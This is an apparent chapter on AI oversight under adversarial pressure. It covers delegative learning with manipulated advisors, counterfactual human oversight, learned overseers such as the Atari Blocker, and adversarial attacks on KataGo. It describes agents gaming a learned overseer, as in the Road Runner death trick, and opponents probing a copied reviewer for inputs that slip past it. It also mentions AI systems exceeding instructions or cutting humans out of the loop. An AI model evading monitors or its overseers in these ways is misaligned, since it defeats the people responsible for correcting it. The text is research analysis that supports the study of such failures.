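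The requirement on β also means that the advisor must become less likely to fall into the trap herself as the horizon grows.

### A merely sane advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy lets the agent see the rewards and requires much less of the human, who must avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal action with some positive probability. The 2019 paper defines the advisor similarly.

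In the three-action environment, she could now choose action 1, which is useless, 99% of the time and action 2 the other 1%. The agent would delegate about a hundred times on average before it saw her take action 2. Her choice would show that the action is safe, and the reward would show that it is better. After that, the agent would no longer need her. If no action is a trap, even an advisor who picks at random is sane.

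This supports part of the case for human review, because the owner of the machine shop only has to know which clauses are ruinous and accept a good one now and then. But she has to know every ruinous clause. Kosoy calls this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" and adds that it makes the model unsuitable for studying how an AI could prevent disasters, since the model assumes that the human can already avoid all of them. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

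### Corrupt states

Both 2017 essays allow for *corrupt states*, in which the advisor's choices are no longer a useful signal. In the October essay, the reward signal can also fail. Kosoy's examples are manipulation of the operator, sabotage of the channel between operator and AI, and replacement of the operator by someone else.

The agent avoids corruption by treating it as another trap. In each hypothesis, Kosoy replaces the corrupt states with a single state that yields no reward and has no exit, and then runs the usual algorithm. The agent does not experiment with manipulating its advisor, because the advisor would never take an action that leads to a corrupt state. According to MIRI, the agent will never have its reward or advice channel corrupted if certain assumptions hold, and by the same reasoning, it will avoid harmful changes to itself.

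One assumption is that a sound advisor's own actions do not lead to corruption. Another is that corruption is avoidable, which in the inverse version means that some policy avoids it for a long time and still gets most of the achievable value. A commenter pointed out that this condition is very weak for small events. Being hit in the face by a brick in round 2 counts as avoidable even if it is certain to happen, because one brick makes little difference in the long run. The condition restricts only corruption that does lasting harm, but that is the kind an opponent wants to cause.

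The inverse version also requires the advisor to act as if the agent would do the worst possible thing from the moment of corruption. Kosoy thinks this requirement is much too strong, because by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

Now suppose the buyer's AI phones the owner in the second week, whatever the shop's AI does. No policy can prevent the corruption, so the theorem does not apply. Treating the manipulated owner as a trap anyway doesn't help. If the call comes in round 100 of 1,000, every policy earns nothing in the modified environment after that, so the best possible total is about 100. An agent that has collected 100 by then has no regret, no matter what the shop loses in the other 900 rounds.

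The algorithm can also draw a false conclusion from her decisions. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses left. Under the true one, an exit clause is useful and the owner accepts it half of the time. Under the false one, it is dangerous and she always strikes it. The opponent has persuaded her that exit clauses invite lawsuits, so she strikes every one. After four strikes, the probability of the true hypothesis falls to about 6%. If the threshold is 10%, the AI discards it and stops proposing exit clauses. The procedure restores a discarded hypothesis only if observations rule out everything on the list and it starts again.

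Adding hypotheses in which someone has manipulated the owner would not repair the proof, because the theorem requires a sane advisor under every hypothesis. If the advisor might not be sane, the fact that she might take an action no longer shows that the action is safe.

In an intermediate case, the shop's AI might be able to move the negotiation into writing or have a lawyer screen the buyer's messages. If that protected the owner, the corruption would be avoidable and the theorem might apply. But avoiding it must also preserve most of the value, and cutting the owner off from the buyer might not do that.

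The framework does handle one kind of adversary. In a forum discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Kosoy described a hypothesis that acts like a hostile agent. It predicts everything correctly until a false prediction can lead the AI into an irreversible mistake. At that point it disagrees with the other hypotheses about a critical action, so the AI delegates to the advisor, whose choice is evidence against the hypothesis. This works because such an adversary exists only in the AI's beliefs and, unlike the buyer's AI, cannot reach the advisor.

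### Plans the advisor does not understand

An advisor whom nobody has manipulated may still fail in situations that the AI has created. In another forum exchange, a commenter granted that the advisor might act sanely when left to herself. But suppose the AI is halfway through a plan to build a nuclear reactor and leaves the next decision to her. If she doesn't understand reactors, her good sense in other situations is little help. The theorem requires her to be sane in every state, including those that only the AI could have created.

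Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and proposed a shared diary. The advisor writes down her reasoning as she works, and the diary counts as part of the environment. She would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so an AI that limits itself to what she might do would have to write the explanation before building one. The commenter replied that this was essentially the same as making the AI transparent. Kosoy accepted the description but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning rule and the diary, without a separate technique.

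Shah raised a similar case, in which an AI that wants paperclips builds a complicated gadget and the advisor doesn't realise that it is a self-replicating nanorobot. Kosoy answered that she would not build complicated things she didn't understand, so the AI could not build them either. It would have to justify its plan in the diary with an explanation that she could have written herself. This limits how far the AI can manipulate her, but Kosoy did not think the limit was strict enough, because the AI could write down every argument for a plan and leave out those against. She hoped to strengthen the defence with ideas from debate between AIs.

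The diary's one clear benefit against an outside opponent is that it gives the AI the owner's reasons as well as her decision. The AI can then check an entry about the demolition or a claim that exit clauses invite lawsuits. But the owner would write down a false belief as sincerely as a true one, and the AI's rule is to imitate the person who wrote the entry.

Shah also asked whether the method was any safer than having a human review all of the AI's actions. Kosoy said that the current version was more or less a way to get such a review with fewer questions, provided the reviewer is conservative. If so, delegation does not make the reviewer any harder to manipulate.

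Wei Dai has argued that the AI's questions to its human advisor may be unsafe. In an exchange with Shah, Dai compared the human to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has passed its tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI could not safely ask her about arbitrary actions. It would have to break the decision into smaller questions that she can handle and infer from her answers what she would say about the whole. If it did this badly, it might corrupt her or draw the wrong conclusion. Shah thought that the AI could take on new kinds of action gradually and people could be very cautious about anything with a large impact. That would give her time, but the AI would still have to recognise which questions she can handle.

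In Kosoy's 2019 model, no question can be unsafe, because asking has no effect of its own. When the agent delegates, the advisor's action affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. In the negotiation, asking may be unsafe, because every question contains a clause that the opponent may have drafted. Kosoy has described a person's failures of judgement about things they cannot comprehend as a special case of corrupt states. But if asking can itself lead to a corrupt state, the agent cannot find out by asking which questions are safe.

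Dai also gave a reason to expect an opposing AI to be better at manipulating a person than another AI would be at protecting her. The manipulator can check whether she has adopted the belief it is promoting, but the defender has no such test of its success, because nobody knows a general way to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

### Later work on asking a mentor

More recent theory does not use the list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a *mentor* what to do. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent never observes this chance and sees only the mentor's choices when it asks. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often.

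They first prove that this is impossible in general. To put numbers on their construction, imagine situations as points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and asking a question in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least nine in ten sections unexplored, and there it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is around 0.001%. A mentor who knows the right action everywhere would certainly survive.

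The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn in settings where no mistake is fatal. Second, an action that the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action, but it asks her for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which she answered with the predicted action. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

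Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible. Regret and the number of questions both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. They describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" if n is large.

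Unlike Kosoy's theorem, the result covers infinitely many states. Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses; the number of states does not appear in it, although Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows in proportion to that number. A more important difference is the standard of comparison. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy, even with a mediocre advisor, as long as she avoids every trap. The agent in the newer work approaches only the mentor's performance. The mentor may make mistakes, but the agent is then only about as safe as she is. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe and suggests that, if there is none, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

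An opponent could exploit the distance check. Because the agent asks only about unfamiliar situations, the opponent would look for a clause that resembles harmless ones and differs in the one respect that matters. The assumption of local generalization rules this out, because it requires situations to be described in such a way that a dangerous clause is not close to a safe one. The agent also has to measure the distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

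These papers allow an adversary. For some classes of policy in the 2024 model, it can choose every situation the agent faces in response to everything that has happened so far. In the negotiation, the buyer's AI could pick each clause after seeing how the owner had answered the previous ones, and the guarantee would still hold. But the model fixes the mentor's policy before the first round, and when the agent asks, she reports what that policy prescribes. The proof therefore no longer applies if the buyer's AI changes how the owner judges clauses halfway through. If it has already persuaded her before the start, the proof still applies, but the agent learns to do almost as well as a manipulated owner.

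One could try to keep the assumption by making her state of mind part of the situation, so that her policy stays the same while her beliefs change. The agent would then have to observe her state of mind, because the proofs assume that it sees the whole situation. The agent would still take her answers as the standard, including those she gives after the phone call.

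## Replacing the reviewer with a learned copy

The owner of the machine shop can read every clause of one contract, but she can't keep up if her AI bargains with a thousand buyers at once and each expects an answer within seconds. Asking her only about doubtful cases reduces the work, but she still has to answer quickly, and the opponent can still influence her. Another approach is to train a model to predict her decisions and let the AI consult the model.

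### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano developed a version of this idea in the mid-2010s. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, Christiano starts from three familiar arrangements. A system may act without supervision, do what a human tells it, or act while a human watches and may override it. He adds a fourth, in which the system almost never asks but acts as if it had:

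1. When the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, 0.001% in his example.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and asks for her judgement, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what she would eventually say if asked, and acts on that prediction.

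A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person on ten of them. These consultations provide training data and keep the person in practice.

The coin also prevents a common fault of trained models, where the cases people check differ from the cases the model meets in use. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that any decision may become a training example, and that the choice of examples comes after the system has decided. As long as the system can't foresee the coin, it can't save its good behavior for the cases somebody checks. A copy trained once on old contracts has no such guarantee, because the next contract may be different.

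But the guarantee covers only average behaviour. If one decision in a million contains a trap, humans will see one trap per 100 billion decisions. In a single contract with 200 clauses, the chance that the owner is consulted is 0.2%, so the copy has to learn about her from other contracts or from what she has said elsewhere. Christiano expects a capable predictor to predict well with little direct evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can tell that the speaker would object to dropping them.

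He prefers a predicted human to a real one because of cost, speed and human error. One person can oversee many machines, and because the system doesn't wait for her, she can think for hours about a decision it made in seconds. A group could even take her place. If the buyer's AI demands an answer by midnight, the shop's AI could act at once on its prediction of what the owner would conclude after a week with a lawyer. Rare consultations also help against an opponent, because the shop could then hold each one in seclusion, with no messages from the buyer.

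Christiano argues that the predictors never need superhuman ability, but he does not claim that good enough ones exist. A system with a weak predictor may make mistakes that a human would have caught. With a strong predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have happened with a real human in the loop. Manipulation is of the second kind, because if the opponent has talked the owner into removing the exit clause, a perfect copy of the owner removes it too. Christiano also leaves open how to ensure that a capable system has no motive to cut the human out, and the predictor gives it another way to do so.

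It is also hard to predict what a person would conclude after long deliberation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, first within 15 seconds and finally after up to about four minutes. The best method predicted their final answers with a mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.138 for always guessing 50%. On political statements the figures were 0.123 and 0.137. That method ignored who was answering, so it predicted a typical respondent and could not copy an individual. The researchers blamed their dataset, in which fast and slow answers were too similar and differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The experiment also predates today's language models.

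### The Atari experiment

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler kind of copy. A human watched an AI agent learn an Atari game and checked each action before it took effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, she replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded every screen, every proposed action and whether the human had blocked it. They then trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to make the same decisions, and it took over from her.

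Two of the researchers watched the agent play for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues set it to block any action it rated as even modestly likely to cause a catastrophe, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a needless block. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

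| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the researchers stopped blocking catastrophes and only punished them, the agent caused far fewer but kept causing some. In Pong, it avoided the forbidden zone for so long that it forgot the penalty, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

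The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. Agents in this game can earn more by dying at a particular moment, because they then repeat part of Level 1, where points come more easily than on Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and the death rate stayed low for a long time, but after about 16 million frames it rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because that position looked unlike the others.

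The first Blocker had learned the reviewers' mistakes along with their good decisions. Saunders and colleagues looked through the 20,000 frames in the training data and spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This worked because they recognised the wrong labels when they looked again, but a manipulated reviewer who rechecked her overrides would confirm them.

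The agent explored at random, without planning to fool anybody, and earned more points for whatever got past the Blocker. An opponent that obtained the copy or could query it could run the same search on purpose, testing thousands of wordings of the address clause and sending only the one that passed. A classifier judges each version afresh, so it would not become suspicious as a human would after receiving thousands of them.

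The experiment was also easier than a contest in that a human could see each catastrophe coming and avert it at the last moment without being good at the game. Saunders and colleagues left out harder cases, such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the loss. The address clause resembles the lost point because nothing goes wrong for three years after the signature.

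They also estimated how much labour the method needs. In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year. A competent defended AI rarely proposes anything disastrous, so a copy of its reviewer has few disasters to learn from.

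### Later learned overseers

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) found that, with the same human labour, a Blocker reproduced the human's decisions 20% more accurately on average when the agent learned a model of its environment than when it did not. With such an agent, the Blocker missed no bad actions in three of four tests, which used different amounts of training data.

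In robotics, learned overseers now do much of the supervision during training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trained a model to mimic a human's rule for intervening, so that the robot asks for help. It improved on an earlier method by 40% in the amount of human takeover required. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used an overseer that switches between the robot's own policy and two automatic forms of assistance. Across five real tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% in a system that relied on an operator, and the success rate rose from 84% to 90%.

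The overseer in *UniIntervene++* learns mainly from the results of its own choices, so an opponent could not corrupt it just by changing a reviewer's mind. But learning this way requires surviving the results, and a trap does not allow that. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety backstop.

The timing of people's interventions can also mislead a learned copy of the reviewer. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and the robot's actions at those moments were hardly worse than at other times. A copy trained on such data would learn to recognise the stall, but the fatal move may have come much earlier.

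*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicted whether each of 181 people would let an AI agent share a piece of personal data. The model was right 85.1% of the time. It refused about 85% of the requests that the person would have refused and 15% of those that the person would have allowed. It was confident about only a quarter of the requests, and it was right on 94.4% of those. Without any record of a person's past decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes.

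The model did worst with people whose decisions varied between areas of life. For one participant, who shared travel and health data freely but guarded financial data, it was right only 49% of the time. An owner who is relaxed about packaging and strict about premises may be just as hard to copy.

An automated reviewer can apply written criteria instead of copying a particular person. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that judges commands by such criteria in the user's place. On 52 real cases in which the assistant had exceeded its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

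Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request for approval. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time and the automated reviewer 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate did not fall. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

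### Copying a manipulated reviewer

A copy reproduces the decisions it learned from, whatever the reasons behind them. Suppose again that one clause in ten is a trap, that the owner at first strikes 80% of the traps and 5% of the safe clauses, and that after the buyer's AI phones her she strikes half of each. If a copy learns only from the earlier decisions and strikes at the same rates, a strike raises the chance that the clause is a trap from 10% to 64%. If it learns only from the later ones, a strike leaves the chance at 10%. If the call comes halfway through the training period and the copy learns the average, it strikes 65% of the traps and 27.5% of the safe clauses, and a strike raises the chance to 21%. Testing the copy against her latest decisions wouldn't reveal the problem, because a copy that perfectly predicted her manipulated decisions would get a perfect score.

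The counterfactual loop has this weakness even before the phone call. The predictor estimates what the owner would *eventually* say, so if the opponent is likely to reach her during her week of deliberation, an accurate prediction already includes the opponent's influence. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) lists a more general form of the problem, in which a predictor may foresee that a hostile agent will gain control of its training signal and produce answers that benefit that agent. Dai also stresses that whoever supplies the correct answers must not see the prediction first, or it could become self-fulfilling. This precaution keeps the copy from influencing the owner, but it doesn't stop the buyer's AI from doing so.

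One remedy is to train the copy before the opponent appears and then leave it unchanged. Standing rules are a simpler form of this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that users write before the agent starts with automated review and with approval of each action. Nothing the buyer's AI tells the owner in the second week can change what she wrote or decided in the first. The protection fails if the opponent began manipulating her early, while the copy was still learning.

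The other remedy is for the shop's AI to predict what the owner would say about a clause if nobody on the buyer's side had ever contacted her. Christiano mentions a similar question, what someone named Bob would say if he had been trained as an overseer, but he builds his proposal on real consultations because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. After the phone call, there is no unmanipulated owner to consult, so nobody can check the prediction.

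Evidence on how well models imitate individuals is mixed, even where researchers can compare the imitation with the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of their simulated versions. On another dataset, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Both papers concern answers to research questions, but a strike depends on more than general attitudes.

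Either remedy can fail because of what the copy reads. If an accurate copy sees the buyer's cover note, it will predict that the owner will find the note convincing. Anthropic's automated reviewer avoids a similar problem because it never sees the assistant's explanations, which might persuade it to approve. The shop could show its copy the clause without the note. But the copy would then miss any useful facts in the note, and it would still have to read the clause, which the opponent also wrote.

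An old copy can still help the AI notice that the owner has changed. If the opponent gets her to strike 12.5% of traps and safe clauses alike, counting her strikes won't reveal the change, but the AI could compare her decisions with the copy's clause by clause. If their errors are independent, a sound owner and her copy would both strike the same clause about 66 times in 1,000 proposals. With the manipulated owner, this would happen about 16 times. The AI could detect the change without knowing which clauses were traps, but it would not know whether the buyer had misled her or she had learned something new about her business.

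### What the copy lacks when the trap is new

A copy of the owner trained last year would approve the address clause, as she would have then, even if the landlord told her about the demolition last week. Christiano counts it as an advantage that a predicted response can change with the circumstances, but it can do so only if the predictor has information about the change. A copy that learns only from her past decisions and the AI's own data has no information about the demolition and can't get it from the landlord.

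The copy may also share the defended AI's blind spots if the two come from similar models, so a clause that one misjudges may get past the other too.

Saunders and colleagues suggested that the system detect unfamiliar situations, block the action, and send it to a human, who can take her time judging it. They added that the detector must have no false negatives, because every new kind of catastrophe must be either blocked or sent to a human. Learning from a mentor requires much the same ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Claude Code uses a cruder rule, returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

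Such rules send the strangest clauses back to the real owner. She may know about the demolition, but she is also the person the buyer's AI can phone. If it has already persuaded her, it could bypass the copy by drafting a clause odd enough that the rules send it to her.

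## What a human reviewer adds in Go and computer-assisted chess

The case for keeping the real owner depends on her being able to notice a danger that a much better negotiator overlooks. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from Go experiments in which nobody tries to manipulate the human.

### How an attacker beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent occupies every empty point next to a group, the group comes off the board. Much of the skill is therefore in judging which groups are safe.

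KataGo evaluates positions with a neural network and then looks ahead. Programmers measure the look-ahead in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions are already superhuman at 64 visits.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained a program to defeat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random play against an old, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

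The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no look-ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

The new attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic group*. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% and plays elsewhere. It often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the ring, when it is too late.

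In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the attacker began the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. They think even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo no longer had any chance, so the ring was a trap in the sense used here.

The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had one last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

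Yet the attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

In ordinary play, even the best human needs a head start to beat a strong Go AI. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones. The stones put him about 18 points ahead, and he protected that lead by avoiding fights, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

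### Attempts to repair the program

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training against the repaired program it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program that used a *vision transformer* instead of the usual convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

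| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with deeper look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
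| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

Each row shows an attacker trained against that program or a closely related one. The rise from 2023 to 2024 therefore reflects better attackers and doesn't mean the repair weakened KataGo. The attackers that beat KataGo needed only 9% to 26% as much computing power for training as KataGo did.

Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. The variants look much the same to people, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned. One other attack got KataGo to give away two stones, apparently to take one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then came back to life. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits,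 but did worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

Contributors have trained stronger networks since then, including some added to KataGo's training site in March and April 2026. There seems to be no published attack on those networks, but it is unclear whether they still have the weakness, because every earlier repair looked sound until someone trained a new attacker.

Using a second Go program as the reviewer would probably not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that even the best humans almost never beat. Human players have also used the ring against several other programs. The programs share a weakness that beginners don't have, perhaps because the programs all learned by playing against themselves and rarely encountered such rings.

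### What a human with a veto could do

No published experiment seems to have given a human a veto over KataGo's moves in games against these attackers. The idea that such a reviewer would help is an inference from what people can do when they play the positions themselves.

The closest thing to a test of what a human reviewer adds is a definition by Tseng and colleagues. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and may hand some decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is *human-robust* if the observer can't find any moments at which doing so would consistently produce a substantially better result. None of the repaired programs meets this standard. In the researchers' judgement, an amateur would defend correctly virtually 100% of the time, by capturing the small group inside the ring or by not giving away the two stones.

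But a real reviewer has no observer to tell her when to step in. Tseng and colleagues include one because a human alone would have to either foresee the program's failures, which they consider unrealistic in many cases, or play better than the program throughout. She also can't wait for KataGo's estimate of its winning chances to fall. In the games KataGo lost at ten million visits, its last chance to win came on average about eight moves before the fastest possible capture, and at that point its estimate usually still favored it to win.

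A veto alone might also be too weak. If the reviewer rejects a move that doesn't respond to the ring, KataGo picks another, which may not respond to it either because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. She would have to choose the saving move herself. In the contract negotiation, by contrast, striking the address clause is enough.

A player can also escape the trap without recognising it. An early version of KataGo became harder to beat partway through the attacker's training. Wang and colleagues suspect that this version made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the threatened group. Tseng and colleagues add that beginners lose this accidental protection as they learn which defensive moves are unnecessary. If a reviewer habitually makes such moves, their overrides would be largely uninformative. The definition of human-robustness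 counts only decisions that the human makes intentionally.

The experiments also favour the human in a way the contract negotiation does not. The attacker gives away so much of the board that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% within ten moves. A reviewer could waste many moves, or take over the whole game, and still win. If the opponent were also better than KataGo at ordinary Go, needless overrides could lose the game.

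The attackers also were not trained against people. When Wang and colleagues' attacker played humans, it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it much. But an opponent trained against KataGo and a human reviewer together would look for positions that fool both, and nobody knows how many such positions exist.

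### Human and engine teams in chess

In *freestyle* chess, players may use computers during the game, and the human usually has the final say. A sponsor in Abu Dhabi funded eight such tournaments online between 2005 and 2008. The best chess programs (*engines*) were already stronger than any human, but Shoresh and Loewenstein report in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that human-engine teams consistently finished first.

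The humans did not have to be strong players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, had won the first tournament, beating teams of grandmasters. Four days earlier, during the event, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. The amateurs used three computers, so some of their advantage may have come from comparing engines rather than from their own judgement of positions.

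By 2007, an engine alone could keep up with most teams. In the sixth tournament, a 32-processor machine playing without human help won the qualifying event against a field of 112 (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But it came sixth in the final, which the team of Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). A single final with ten entrants can't show whether the Rajlichs won through judgement, preparation or luck.

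A larger comparison gives a less clear result. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2013) compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves. The freestyle teams agreed with Stockfish's choices more often and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

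The computers did well on errors mainly because of one series of engine matches, which allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events. The comparison also treats Stockfish's judgement as the truth, so a human's override of an engine would count as an error even if it was made to avoid a danger that both the engine and Stockfish had missed.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study the choice between human and engine moves. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead. When they disagreed, a *manager* decided whose move to play. A team's score was its average over 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

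At nearly equal strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. The table shows what different managers achieved with the same two players.

| How the team chose between the two moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | Between 0.35 and 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine judged both moves | Up to 0.50 |
| A network that had learned when to trust which player | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

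The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself. As a manager it did much worse, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would also play the moves that followed, when Maia or Leela would play them. A human reviewer has a similar problem, because she may save the ring in Go with a move that works only if KataGo follows it up correctly.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. With the first of these, both realistic managers still did better than Leela alone, but neither did with the two stronger versions. The oracle still gained a lot, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker player apparently still had a few very valuable moves to contribute, but the realistic managers couldn't find them.

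The oracle's score probably overstates what a human-like player knows, because the oracle could see how the game would continue after either move. A manager with that much foresight might gain from almost any second suggestion. The simulation also contained no deliberate traps. Even so, the results suggest that a weaker partner's useful moves become harder to pick out as the gap in strength grows.

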